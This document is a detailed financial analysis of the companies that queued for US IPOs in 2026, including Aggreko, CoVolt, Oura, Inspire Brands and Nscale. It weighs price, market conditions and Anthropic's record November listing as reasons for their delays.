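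The private equity firms TDR Capital and I Squared Capital took Aggreko off the London stock market in 2021 in a $3.6 billion deal. Private equity firms usually sell the companies they buy within several years, so a listing in 2026 was about due. Advisers told Sky News that New York suited Aggreko better than London because so much of its business was now in the US (*Temporary power supplier Aggreko to file for US listing*, 2026).

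Bloomberg's sources expected a valuation of about $15 billion, while Sky News reported about $20 billion and said the owners would keep most of their shares. An IPO of $1.5 billion would sell at most a tenth of the company. Even the lower valuation looks high, because Aggreko would earn only $160 million a year at its first-half rate. Investors would be paying more than 90 times its annual profit, unless the $15 billion includes its debt.

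Aggreko's owners had picked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America for the listing by 27 March, long before the August rush. Bloomberg's *TDR, I Squared Are Said to Select Banks for Aggreko’s US IPO* (2026) reported that day that the listing could come in the second half of the year. Bloomberg's report that Anthropic might list in October appeared the same day, so it can't have prompted the choice of banks.

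Aggreko sent its draft to the SEC on 15 May and published its prospectus on 24 August, 101 days later. A normal review takes two or three months, so the company was in no obvious hurry. Publishing on 24 August meant that the compulsory 15-day wait before the roadshow ended on 8 September, the day after Labor Day, when the autumn season opens. A company with no interest in Anthropic could well have chosen the same date.

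Aggreko could have started its roadshow ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, provided the SEC had finished its review, but it did not. Renaissance Capital's *Aggreko* still showed no price range on 25 November, six days after Anthropic's debut.

Aggreko does not seem to have explained the wait publicly. It left the timing open when it announced the filing (Aggreko, 2026), and Sky News reported that it could choose when to list over the following 12 months. US rules also let foreign companies use older accounts than American companies can, so the mid-November limit on half-year figures did not force Aggreko to decide.

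Aggreko was still planning its IPO after Anthropic listed. In a November filing, it named Albert Manifold, whom BP had sacked as chairman in May, as a director who would join in connection with the IPO, according to The Irish Times' *Ousted BP chair Albert Manifold to join Aggreko board after IPO* (2026).

### CoVolt Power

CoVolt builds large solar farms, battery storage and high-voltage power lines for power producers, utilities and data centre operators. Its revenue fell 32% to $308 million in the first half of 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *Solar project developer CoVolt Power files for an estimated $200 million IPO* (2026). Adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs, fell 20% to $42.3 million.

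CoVolt's 32% fall in half-year revenue is unwelcome for a company going public, but it looks worse than the recent trend. The company's figures imply revenue of about $453 million in the first half of 2025 and $288 million in the second, so the latest half-year was slightly better than the one before. Such swings are normal for a business built on large projects. Renaissance Capital's *CoVolt Power* describes contracts that typically take 12 to 18 months, mostly for a lump sum.

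CoVolt's owners include funds connected with the hedge fund firms Davidson Kempner and Man Group, according to *Hedge Fund Giants Stand to Gain from CoVolt IPO* (Taub, 2026). A listing would give the funds a market price for their stakes and eventually an easier way to sell.

SOLV Energy, a larger builder of solar and battery projects, gives a rough idea of what CoVolt might be worth. When SOLV set its IPO terms in January, the middle of its price range valued the business at 2.1 times annual revenue and 15.6 times EBITDA, according to Renaissance Capital's *Solar project builder SOLV Energy sets terms for $482 million IPO* (2026). Either ratio would value CoVolt at about $1.3 billion, if its first-half EBITDA is doubled to get a yearly figure. Investors would probably want a lower price, since CoVolt's revenue has just dropped by a third.

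CoVolt filed confidentially on 8 May, more than three weeks before Anthropic did. Six days later it changed its name to CoVolt, having traded as Signal Energy and Applied High Voltage. CoVolt Power (2026) presented the change as part of its move from solar contractor to "a broader power infrastructure platform". That brought the company closer to what investors were buying that spring, when the geothermal company Fervo and the engine maker INNIO both sold shares above the midpoint of their price ranges.

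CoVolt Power published its prospectus on 21 August, so it too could have started a roadshow just after Labor Day. It is unclear whether it did. The company had warned in August that the offering depended on market conditions, and later coverage appears to record neither a first trade nor a withdrawal. A quiet delay is the most likely explanation, because even a $200 million IPO on the New York Stock Exchange normally gets some attention on its first day, but the evidence is too weak to count this as a postponement.

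### Oura Health

Oura gets most of its revenue from selling rings and the rest from subscriptions. In September it had 5.7 million paying members and expected 90% revenue growth for the year to 30 September, according to the Associated Press's *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026). It also told investors that it was profitable.

*Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO* (Primack, 2026) reported that the fund manager Fidelity owned 10.9% of Oura before the IPO and the venture firm Forerunner owned 9.3%. Oura proposed to sell 50 million shares at $40 to $44 each, of which 13.5 million were new. Most of the money would therefore have gone to existing shareholders, who would have received about $1.5 billion at the middle of the range, while the company would have received about $570 million before costs.

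Neither side had to sell in a hurry. Oura had raised more than $1.5 billion from venture investors, and in February it had completed a $534 million tender offer, in which existing shareholders can sell some of their stock. That made it easier to refuse a low price. It also made the price matter more than usual, because the sellers mainly wanted a good return on shares they already owned.

The valuations that circulated for Oura were $13.5 billion at the middle of the range and $15.6 billion at the top. These were 23% and 42% above the $11 billion that 金融界 reported for its last private funding round, but the higher figure is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts shares the company may have to issue later, for example to staff with options.

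Private valuations usually count those shares too. If they are included and the new shares in the IPO are left out, a price of about $32, a fifth below the bottom of the range, would have matched the $11 billion. Oura may therefore have turned down a price that would have valued it above its last private round, though nobody has reported what investors were willing to pay.

Chief executive Tom Hale called off the sale on 29 September, hours before Oura was due to set its offer price. The SEC had not yet cleared the registration, as Telecompaper's *Oura postpones share offering amid IPO market uncertainty* noted, so either side could still withdraw. Hale said Oura had "the luxury of choosing our moment". He blamed uncertainty in the IPO market and said demand had been strong.

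There is some support for the claim about demand. A person familiar with the sale told Primack that investors had ordered about five times as many shares as Oura was offering. At the middle of the range, that would be more than $10 billion of orders. But the same person said that many of those investors weren't necessarily willing to pay the top price. Wang (2026), in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, later reported that few long-only investors took part. (Wang called it Oura's "recent IPO", but Oura never completed the sale, so this must refer to the orders.)

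The two accounts can both be true, since inflated orders from hedge funds could explain much of the total. A company in that position could probably have sold its shares, only for the price to fall as the hedge funds sold theirs.

People outside Oura mostly blamed the price for its pulled IPO. *Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (Chittum, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said some investors had stayed out because of the valuation. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Chittum that companies "always blame it on market conditions" and never admit they expected too much. Kat Siu of the research firm IPOX thought the valuation was defensible for an "AI-enabled digital-health platform" but "pretty hefty" for a maker of rings. Oura's sales supported the second description.

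Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, compared Oura with two earlier consumer companies that had pitched themselves to investors on health and activity. Shares in Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, had fallen more than 82% from their 2019 offer price, and shares in the camera maker GoPro had fallen more than 94% from their 2014 offer price. He also found Oura's excuse unconvincing, since the S&P 500 was up more than 13% for the year and within 1% of its record.

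An index of large established companies can stay near its record while investors become much more careful about new ones, which weakens that last argument. Primack's source said that swings in bond yields and oil prices had contributed to the problem, and Renaissance Capital told the Associated Press that higher interest rates and worries about AI spending had already slowed IPOs in the third quarter. Rising yields are especially harmful to a company like Oura, which investors would be buying for its growth. The most likely explanation combines the two. Investors had become less willing to pay high prices for new shares, and Oura's shareholders preferred to wait rather than accept that.

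By 21 October Oura had still not revived the sale.

### Inspire Brands

Inspire owns Dunkin', Arby's, Buffalo Wild Wings, Jimmy John's, Sonic and Baskin-Robbins. Customers spent about $33.4 billion at its restaurants worldwide in 2025. Inspire's own revenue is smaller, because franchisees run many of the restaurants, keep most of what customers pay and give Inspire a royalty. Inspire filed confidentially, so investors could not see its revenue or profit in August.

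The private equity firm Roark Capital created Inspire in 2018 and bought Dunkin' two years later for $11.3 billion, according to Reuters. AJC reported in *Atlanta-based owner of Arby’s, Dunkin’ files for IPO* (2026) that Inspire wanted to use the IPO proceeds to repay some of its loans. Roark was reportedly seeking a valuation of roughly $20 billion, according to Small's *Dunkin’ and Buffalo Wild Wings Owner Files for $20 Billion IPO* (2026). The IPO was expected to raise $2 billion, which would represent about a tenth of the company. 金融界 thought that the remaining debt, higher wages and food costs, and pressure on lower-income customers might hold down the valuation.

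Roark was already talking to possible advisers on 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *Roark Is Said to Weigh $2 Billion IPO of Dunkin’ Owner Inspire* (2026). That was three weeks before Bloomberg reported Anthropic's October plan. Inspire filed its draft on 8 May, the same day as CoVolt.

Lipschultz (2026) reported in *Roark Said to Pick Banks for Dunkin' Owner's $2 Billion US IPO* that JPMorgan and Bank of America led Inspire Brands' IPO, with Barclays, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also involved. All five banks were also working on Aggreko's IPO. Three of the four bankers Bloomberg quoted in August about the rush were from Barclays, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America, so their banks were working on two of the IPOs in it.

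Inspire's actions in the autumn are unclear. To start trading by 2 November, the day before the election, it would have had to publish a prospectus by about 10 October, even at SpaceX's pace. Wang's October account of delayed offerings does not mention Inspire, but it is mainly about technology companies, and Inspire could have delayed without announcing it.

### Whether an AI or power theme helped

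Morgan Stanley's Eddie Molloy said in August that IPOs outside the fashionable industries were harder to sell. Oura's failure seems to support this, since it was the best-known company in the queue without an AI theme. But companies with an AI theme did no better in the following weeks.

Holtec Nuclear makes equipment for nuclear plants and is developing a small reactor. In early September it set terms that would have raised $825 million and valued it at $9.4 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Nuclear plant equipment provider Holtec Nuclear sets terms for $825 million IPO* (2026). It postponed its listing later that month and blamed energy costs, trade tensions, wars and fears of inflation. Bamboo Insurance and the petrol station company EG Group, neither of which had an AI theme, also postponed. So did several data-centre companies, including Nscale and SB Energy.

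Accelevation, which supplies power equipment to data centres, is the most useful comparison with Oura because it went ahead a day later. Its shares began trading on 30 September after it raised $540 million, according to Law360's *Kirkland-Led Data Center Infrastructure Firm Prices $540M IPO*. The sum was 18% less than the $660 million estimated earlier from its price range (Law360's *Data Center Power Provider Accelevation Eyes $660M IPO*), though its link to data centres may have helped it to find buyers. A company could evidently still list that week if it accepted less money.

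Drug developers had more success completing their IPOs, accounting for eight of the 11 companies that raised at least $100 million between mid-September and the end of October. Most of them sell shares to funds that specialise in biotechnology, which would have little reason to save their money for Anthropic. This fits one investor's forecast to ION Analytics that small IPOs with a specialised following would still find buyers.

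The comparison has two weaknesses. News reports name the companies that postponed much more reliably than those that never set a date, so nobody can work out a success rate for each theme. The labels are also partly marketing. Siu could describe Oura as an AI company of sorts, while Taub introduced CoVolt, which builds power lines for data centres, as an IPO unrelated to AI.

If the theme had any effect by October, it may well have been harmful. Investors had become nervous about the cost of AI infrastructure, and most of the companies on Wang's list of delays build it. In May the same theme had let companies sell shares above their price ranges. A company choosing when to list would have gained more from judging that change correctly than from listing before Anthropic.

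### Price, market conditions or Anthropic

The explanations that Chittum, Primack and the Associated Press reported for Oura's postponement did not include Anthropic taking Oura's investors. When Chittum returned to the subject about two weeks later, Ritter again described the season's cancelled IPOs as "a question of price". Grice reported that Renaissance Capital's analysts similarly told clients that companies had prepared their IPOs with expectations that looked too high for a choppier market.

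The dates also make it unlikely that Oura's buyers had run out of money because of Anthropic. On 29 September Anthropic had not published a prospectus, and its shares would not trade for another seven weeks, so funds did not have to pay for any yet. Some may have been saving cash in advance, but the academic evidence suggests this has a small effect on price. Braun and Larrain found an effect of 0.66% in emerging markets, which would be 28 cents a share at the middle of Oura's $4-wide price range.

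It is harder to rule out that Anthropic drew investors' attention away from Oura. Bloomberg's unnamed sources had said in August that long-term investors were difficult to reach with Anthropic's listing so close, and those investors largely stayed away from Oura. But long-only funds would also be the first to avoid a company with a high valuation, because they still hold the shares after hedge funds have sold. Oura held a full roadshow, so these investors could hear its case, and reports that some objected to the valuation suggest that they had studied it.

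Two people told Wang in October that companies were reluctant to compete with Anthropic for investors' attention and money. This is the most direct evidence of crowding out, but the sources are anonymous and the claim does not identify any of these four companies. Aggreko's behaviour is consistent with it. The company was ready in late August, stayed out of the market while Anthropic prepared and sold its shares, and kept working on its own IPO. But a company that disliked the market's prices would have done the same. If Anthropic did influence Aggreko, it more likely made the company wait than hurry.

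Reporters picked these four companies because they might list soon, so the four are a poor sample for measuring demand. None is known to have listed before Anthropic, so their records cannot show whether listing first would have helped them. The records are much better evidence of how the rush began. Aggreko, CoVolt and Inspire had filed drafts with the SEC by 15 May, before Anthropic filed its own, and at least two had been preparing since March, so the August news about Anthropic can at most have changed their timetables.

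Aggreko's eventual price range may provide further evidence of whether Anthropic's IPO crowded out other listings. If Aggreko has to accept much less than $15 billion after Anthropic's IPO, its price was probably the obstacle. A quick sale near that figure, in a market no better than September's, would make crowding out a more plausible explanation.

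## Company records: Nscale and other data-centre companies

Nscale had a huge building programme to finance, which gave it a stronger reason to hurry than any other company lining up in August to list. But by early December it had postponed its IPO until 2027. SB Energy and Switch, the other two data-centre companies Bloomberg named, had also postponed theirs.

### What Nscale's prospectus showed

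Nscale builds data centres and rents their computing power to AI developers. It split from an Australian cryptocurrency-mining group in 2024. Its directors include Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, and Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive, according to The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026). In August it hoped to raise up to $3 billion in an IPO as soon as September, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026).

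Nscale published its prospectus on 18 September for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). SpaceX and Anthropic each also used 22 banks, but to sell at least 25 times as much stock.

The IPO market was very quiet at the time. 杨 cites a Bloomberg total of $161.4 billion for the year, only $0.8 billion more than Bloomberg's figure on 19 August.

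The prospectus and the documents that Nscale showed investors described a small business with an enormous order book:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $140.6 million |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | $1.02 billion |
| Signed contracts | About $103 billion |
| Average length of contract | 5.7 years |
| Contracted revenue per year | About $18 billion |
| AI chips installed | 25,000 |
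| AI chips active or under contract | 461,000 |

The revenue, loss and chip figures come from Deutscher, and the contract lengths come from The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. At its first-half rate, Nscale would take in about $280 million a year, so its contracts would bring in roughly 64 times its current revenue. It had installed only about 5% of the chips.

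Nscale's order book can grow much faster than its business, because a contract counts in full on the day it is signed. The total was about $51 billion in early August and doubled within a month. Anthropic's contract accounted for about 86% of the increase. In a smaller deal that month, the robot maker Figure AI agreed to rent up to 100,000 chips from Nscale, and Nscale took a stake in Figure. If Figure failed, Nscale would lose both a customer and an investment.

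Nscale had raised a lot of money by then, mostly as debt. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion of loans for its sites in Texas and North Carolina, both with investment-grade ratings. Lenders were evidently still willing to finance individual sites that week.

Nscale also tried to raise $3.5 billion before the IPO. The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported on 4 September that about $2 billion would come from the chip maker Nvidia and $1.5 billion from investors led by the hedge fund Third Point. Under the agreement of 15 September, Nvidia would instead provide $1 billion and the other investors $2.1 billion. *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company finally raised $3.36 billion, which apparently includes Nvidia's $1 billion, due in November.

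That was close to the target, so professional investors had not lost interest in Nscale in late September. But they were mostly buying convertible notes, loans that the holder can turn into shares. A noteholder can keep the loan if the shares do badly, so the sale showed less confidence in Nscale than an IPO of the same size would have.

Nscale had $5.5 billion of debt by November, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). In its updated prospectus, the company warned, "We will require additional capital to fund our business."

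### The contract with Anthropic

In August, Aker, a Norwegian investment company whose second-largest holding is Nscale, disclosed Nscale's contract of roughly $45 billion in a regulatory announcement. The announcement did not identify the customer, but Reuters named Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. CNBC reported the deal on 26 August. Nscale's September prospectus included Anthropic's commitment in the $103 billion total.

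A Chinese headline of 20 October caused some confusion by describing Nscale as still in talks with Anthropic about a $45 billion order. The August contract had already been signed, since the prospectus had included it a month earlier, so the headline may have referred to a second order. If so, they had probably not signed it by early December, when reports still gave $44.6 billion as the value of Anthropic's contract.

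For that sum, Anthropic gets about 460 megawatts of computing capacity for six years at Monarch, a campus that Nscale is building in West Virginia. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they use. The campus will have its own power plant, and Nscale expects to have up to two gigawatts there by the first half of 2028. Anthropic's share is less than a quarter of that, so Nscale needs other tenants.

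Eastmoney reported from the registration documents that Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money for the project or to start operating on time. The $44.6 billion is therefore much less certain than the word "contracted" suggests. Lenders will also want to see the contract before they put up the money, though Nscale could lose the contract without their loans.

The profit on the deal depends heavily on interest rates. If Nscale borrowed all of the $30 billion minimum that Anthropic's data centre requires, at 8% interest, and repaid $5 billion at the end of each of the six years, it would pay $8.4 billion in interest. After repaying the loan, it would have about $6.2 billion left from Anthropic's payments to cover electricity, staff, taxes and profit. Each extra percentage point of interest would reduce that by $1.05 billion. The actual result could be better, because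 some of the money will come from selling shares and the site will still have some value after six years. Construction delays could make it worse, because Nscale has to start paying interest before Anthropic starts paying rent.

### Microsoft's three projects

Reports that Microsoft "left" Nscale or "cancelled" a project refer to different places:

| Site | What Microsoft had agreed | What happened |
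|---|---|---|
| Monarch, West Virginia | A letter of intent in March for up to 1.35 gigawatts | Microsoft left in the summer, and Anthropic took 460 megawatts in August |
| Essex, England | To use chips at a £2 billion data centre planned for 2027 | Microsoft cancelled in October |
| Narvik, Norway | To add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips to its existing lease, in April | No cancellation reported |

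In March, Nscale (2026) presented Microsoft's interest in Monarch as a major collaboration, but it was based on a letter of intent, which normally commits neither side to a final contract. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* reported that Microsoft withdrew during the summer, which opened the site to Anthropic. Google also turned the capacity down. Anthropic replaced Microsoft as the main tenant, but took only about a third of the capacity Microsoft had considered.

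The English project had been in trouble since at least July. Its 90-megawatt connection to the electricity grid would not be ready for the planned opening, according to *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026). Microsoft's cancellation became public on 18 October, and Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, saw it as a threat to the listing. The project is small next to Monarch, but Nscale's failure to build it on time mattered because investors were being asked to trust that the company could meet its schedules.

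Microsoft remained a customer. In December Eastmoney still listed it among the companies for which Nscale had promised to build data centres.

### How the IPO slipped to 2027

Nscale's planned IPO date moved back several times. In August the plan was to list in September, but the filing date then suggested mid-October. On 22 October Reuters reported that the IPO would come later in the year. By 10 November The Telegraph was reporting that Nscale might wait until 2027 (Dobler, 2026, *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027*). Reports in December said the IPO would take place in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though the date could still change.

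In the first explanation to emerge, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly because Nscale had to answer comments from SEC staff. That is plausible, because a company may publish its prospectus before the SEC has finished reviewing it, and Nscale did file an updated version in November. But this explains a delay of weeks much better than one of five months.

The price was probably a bigger obstacle. In September Nscale was reportedly hoping for a valuation of $35 billion, which the Financial Times' Alphaville blog thought looked "heroic", according to The Week. Investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion instead, Eastmoney reported. (Some headlines, including 界面's *英国AI云服务商Nscale据报考虑推迟350亿美元IPO* (2026), called it a $35 billion IPO. That figure was the hoped-for value of the whole company, and the sale itself was for up to $3 billion.)

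Raising $3 billion at a valuation of $35 billion would mean selling about 9% of the company. At $17.5 billion, the middle of the investors' range, the existing owners would have had to give up about 17% to raise the same amount.

Nscale's new valuation range was 10% to 30% above the $14.6 billion valuation at which investors last bought shares, in March. Reports of a "fall" can mislead because they compare the range with $35 billion, a valuation at which nobody had yet invested. The gain since March was small for a company that had since signed a $44.6 billion contract. The March investors may already have expected a large tenant at Monarch, since Microsoft signed its letter of intent that month. Investors in the autumn may also have doubted whether Nscale could raise the money to build.

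Nscale had previously stated that it had enough resources for at least 12 months, but in November its updated prospectus said it would need more money in the coming year. SEC staff often ask companies to justify such statements, so the change may have resulted from the SEC's review, though the reports don't connect the two. Chief operating officer Justin Osofsky also slowed hiring until the IPO was complete.

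东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) said Nscale delayed its IPO to 2027 because investors had become less confident about AI infrastructure and because projects in Britain and Norway had run into construction problems. Neither reason has much to do with Anthropic's IPO.

The postponement leaves Nscale without the more than $3 billion that a fully successful IPO would have raised, about a tenth of the $30 billion it needs for Anthropic's data centre. That money could also have helped Nscale borrow, because lenders are more willing to lend to a company whose shareholders have put in plenty of money and would lose it first. If lenders provided 80% of the $30 billion, Nscale would need to raise the other $6 billion by selling shares, and the IPO could have supplied half of that.

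### A supplier that is also a rival

Nscale and Anthropic wanted money from many of the same investors, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were leading both sales. Until Anthropic listed, stock-market investors could bet on Claude's growth only indirectly, for example by buying shares in a supplier. About 43% of Nscale's order book came from Anthropic, so Nscale's shares would have offered such a bet. Investors would have less need of a substitute once they could buy Anthropic itself, which gave Nscale a reason to list first that a ring maker or a restaurant chain did not have.

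Nscale also benefits when Anthropic does well, because Anthropic has to pay it for six years. According to *同行IPO集体退潮，Anthropic独闯11月中旬窗口* (张, 2026), Anthropic told potential investors that it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and was generating cash. Nscale's contract would cost Anthropic about $7.4 billion a year, or 11% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic should have little trouble paying after an IPO and private sale that together raised $119.5 billion.

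The greater risk is that Nscale will not finish the building, and Anthropic's success does little to reduce that risk. This may explain why Nscale did not revive its IPO that year after Anthropic's strong debut on 19 November.

Nscale also depends on Anthropic much more than Anthropic depends on Nscale. Without Anthropic, Nscale would lose more than two-fifths of its order book. Anthropic has contracts of $50 billion with Fluidstack, another builder of data centres, and $45 billion with SpaceX, so it has other suppliers if Monarch is late.

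The crowding out that researchers have measured is far too small to explain the gap in valuation. At Braun and Larrain's 0.66%, Nscale would lose about $20 million on a $3 billion sale. Investors suggested a valuation for the whole company at least $11 billion below what Nscale had hoped for. 张 had also described the valuation as nearly halved by 19 October, a week before Anthropic published its prospectus and a month before investors had to pay for its shares.

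Nscale seems like a company that should list before a much larger one does, because it needs the money whatever happens. It may have waited because the pre-IPO notes had given it more time, or because it could not sell shares in October at a price its owners would accept. The hiring slowdown suggests the second explanation.

Nscale may benefit from the delay if it does list in March. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital told Chittum that investors who make money on IPOs put it back into later ones, and that a successful Anthropic listing could help in 2027. A March listing would also come before most of Anthropic's insiders could sell their shares, if they are under the usual 180-day lock-up, which would end in mid-May.

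### SB Energy, Switch, AirTrunk and Firmus

The Reuters article of 22 October, *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, is the best overview of the postponements. It reported that a full autumn calendar of technology IPOs was "down to just Anthropic". Drug developers were still listing that month, so this was not true of the whole market.

Wang attributed the delays mainly to rising interest rates, which had contributed to a steep fall in the shares and bonds of CoreWeave and other companies that rent out AI computing power. Investors were also asking whether demand would ever justify the cost of so many data centres. Two unnamed people cited in the article gave reluctance to compete with Anthropic as an additional reason.

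**SB Energy** reportedly wanted its US listing to value it at $50 billion, although it had not yet brought any facilities into operation, according to Grice. Critics attacked the valuation, and by 5 October the company had postponed the listing. Neither Grice nor Wang quotes a reason from the company. The price was very likely a large part of the problem, since investors balked at valuing Nscale at $35 billion even though it had five data centres running and some revenue.

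**Switch**, which had filed confidentially for a US listing, had pushed its IPO back to later in the year, sources told Wang. The delay may have been short, since Bloomberg had reported in August that Switch could list "as soon as November", and a December date would also fit Wang's description. Switch did not immediately respond to Reuters, and its reason for the delay is unknown.

Reuters reported that **AirTrunk REIT** and **Firmus** had "pulled or paused" their offerings, but did not say which had done what, where they had planned to list, or what reasons they gave. AirTrunk is an Australian data-centre company owned by a group led by the investment firm Blackstone, and a REIT is a company that owns property and pays most of its income to shareholders. Firmus, which also began in Australia, builds AI data centres, and Nvidia is one of its backers. Neither was among the seven companies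 in Bloomberg's August article.

The missing locations make it harder to tell why the two companies retreated. If they had planned to list in Australia or Asia, they would have relied more on local investors, and Anthropic's sale would be a less convincing explanation. A general loss of confidence in AI infrastructure would affect them wherever they listed.

Elice, a South Korean AI company, somewhat supports that view, although reports about it conflict. Wang wrote that it had shelved its listing. A day earlier, Chittum had reported that its shares fell 32% on their first day, the worst debut on record for a South Korean company that raised more than $100 million. Chittum's account is more convincing because it gives a trading result and cites Dealogic as its source for the record. Either way, investors' doubts about AI companies had spread well beyond New York.

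### The August queue in early December

| Company | Plan in August | Last clear news by early December | Reason reported for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggreko | Possibly before Anthropic | Still planning its IPO in late November | No public explanation |
| CoVolt Power | Possibly before Anthropic | Public filing in August, no listing recorded | No public explanation |
| Oura Health | As soon as September | Postponed on 29 September | Uncertainty in the IPO market, according to its chief executive |
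| SB Energy | Autumn | Postponed by 5 October | None from the company; critics objected to the valuation |
| Nscale | As soon as September | Moved to early 2027, most likely March | SEC comments, then weaker investor confidence and construction problems |
| Inspire Brands | Possibly before the 3 November election | No listing recorded | No public explanation |
| Switch | As soon as November | Pushed back in October to later in 2026 | None from the company |

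Only Oura's reason comes from a named executive, and people close to that sale gave a less flattering one. Companies have a motive to blame the market or the regulator, because it lets them keep their asking price when they return to the same investors. Ritter's explanation, that companies asked for too much, fits Oura, Nscale and probably SB Energy. There is too little information about the other four to judge.

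Unnamed sources also have motives. A fund that wants to buy Nscale cheaply gains if newspapers report that $16 billion is a fair price, and a banker may prefer to blame a failed sale on Anthropic rather than on the bank's own valuation advice. A company's actions are usually better evidence than what people say about it. Nscale's hiring slowdown, for example, suggests that it had much less choice about its delay than Oura did.

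Outsiders may eventually be able to check one of the reasons. The SEC publishes its letters to companies, usually no sooner than 20 business days after it has finished with a registration. If Nscale lists in March, the SEC's letters to it should show what SEC staff asked in the autumn and how long the company took to answer.

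## Market prices before and after Anthropic's listing

The companies in the August queue were planning around an Anthropic listing date that kept changing. In late August, reports put the first trade in late September or early October. Reports on 5 September put it in the last days before the 3 November election, and by 22 October Reuters expected mid-November. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, which Primack took as a sign that trading could begin before Thanksgiving.

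Anthropic does not seem to have explained the delay. The most likely reason is its accounts. The October prospectus had figures only to the end of June, which would expire on 12 November, and Primack thought investors might want third-quarter figures before the shares traded. Companies rarely have those ready before late October. Anthropic began its roadshow on 10 November, exactly 15 days after it published, which is about as fast as the rules allow.

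The delay gave companies that wanted to list before Anthropic ten weeks after Labor Day to do so, instead of the two to four weeks in the August timetable. Few technology companies used the extra time, so a lack of time can't have stopped the rest.

Companies that wanted to list after Anthropic fared worse. Under the August timetable, they could have listed in the second half of October using accounts to the end of June. By November those accounts were too old to use, and there were only four trading days between Anthropic's debut and Thanksgiving. Listing in those days would have required a roadshow at the same time as Anthropic's. Most companies that still wanted to follow Anthropic would now have to list in December or 2027.

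### The market from October to mid-November

Share prices became much more volatile while these companies waited. CoreWeave fell 15.5% on 14 October, part of a slide that Reuters linked to rising interest rates.

Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and also lower the present value of distant profits. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today to an investor who wants a return of 8% a year, but only about $42 to one who wants 9%. The extra percentage point lowers the value by about 9%.

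AI shares rose on the first trading day in Asia after Anthropic published its prospectus. Japan's Nikkei index gained 2.2% on 27 October, following gains in the US, according to EconoTimes' *Japan’s Nikkei Rises 2.2% as AI Shares Rally After Anthropic Filing* (2026). Advantest, which makes equipment for testing chips, was up more than 10%, and the technology investor SoftBank was up 7%.

The rally was brief. Alphabet closed down almost 13% on 29 October, its largest fall on record, and the next day Intel had its worst day in more than forty years. 金融界's *AI融资承压且科技股遭血洗后 Anthropic欲赴日本募资35亿美元 亟需现金护航AI算力扩张* (2026) linked both falls to closer scrutiny of when AI investment would pay back in cash. CoreWeave's financing costs had jumped, and Alphabet and Amazon were taking on more debt while spending more cash than they brought in.

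The worst day was 5 November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell about 6%, and US technology shares lost roughly $2.5 trillion in value, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 trillion IPO in doubt as AI sell-off spooks investors* (Koopman, 2026). Three large investors told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic would have to accept less than the $1.5 trillion valuation then under discussion, and one suggested about $1 trillion. A PitchBook analyst thought a postponement would become more likely if the fall continued.

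Anthropic went ahead five days later. That week Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and by 18 November the Nasdaq had fallen about another 4%, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). Condon (2026), in *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount*, described investors afraid of an AI bubble, rising financing costs and Democrats promising to crack down on the industry.

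### The price and the proceeds

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for up to $64.35 billion. The IPO would have been smaller than SpaceX's. Some reports already called it the largest ever because they included a separate $26 billion private sale of shares.

On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share and raised the number of shares to 980 million, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors had called that valuation too high.

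The $81.3 billion does not include the over-allotment option, which covered another 147 million shares. The banks took all of them, and when the sale closed on 20 November Anthropic (2026) gave the full total as 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion. Before commissions and costs, the like-for-like comparisons with SpaceX are:

| | Anthropic | SpaceX | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offering | $81.3 billion | $75.0 billion | +8.5% |
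| With the over-allotment option | $93.5 billion | $86.25 billion | +8.5% |

The difference is the same in both rows because each option came to 15% of the basic offering. The $85.7 billion often reported as SpaceX's total is the amount left after commissions and costs, according to its quarterly report. Anthropic holds the record by either measure. About $2 billion of Anthropic's total went to existing shareholders, including the seven co-founders, who each sold shares worth about $280 million.

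The shares had lost most of their early gain by the end of their second day:

| Time | Price | Against the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, low | About $85 | +2% |
| 20 November, close | About $89 | +7% |

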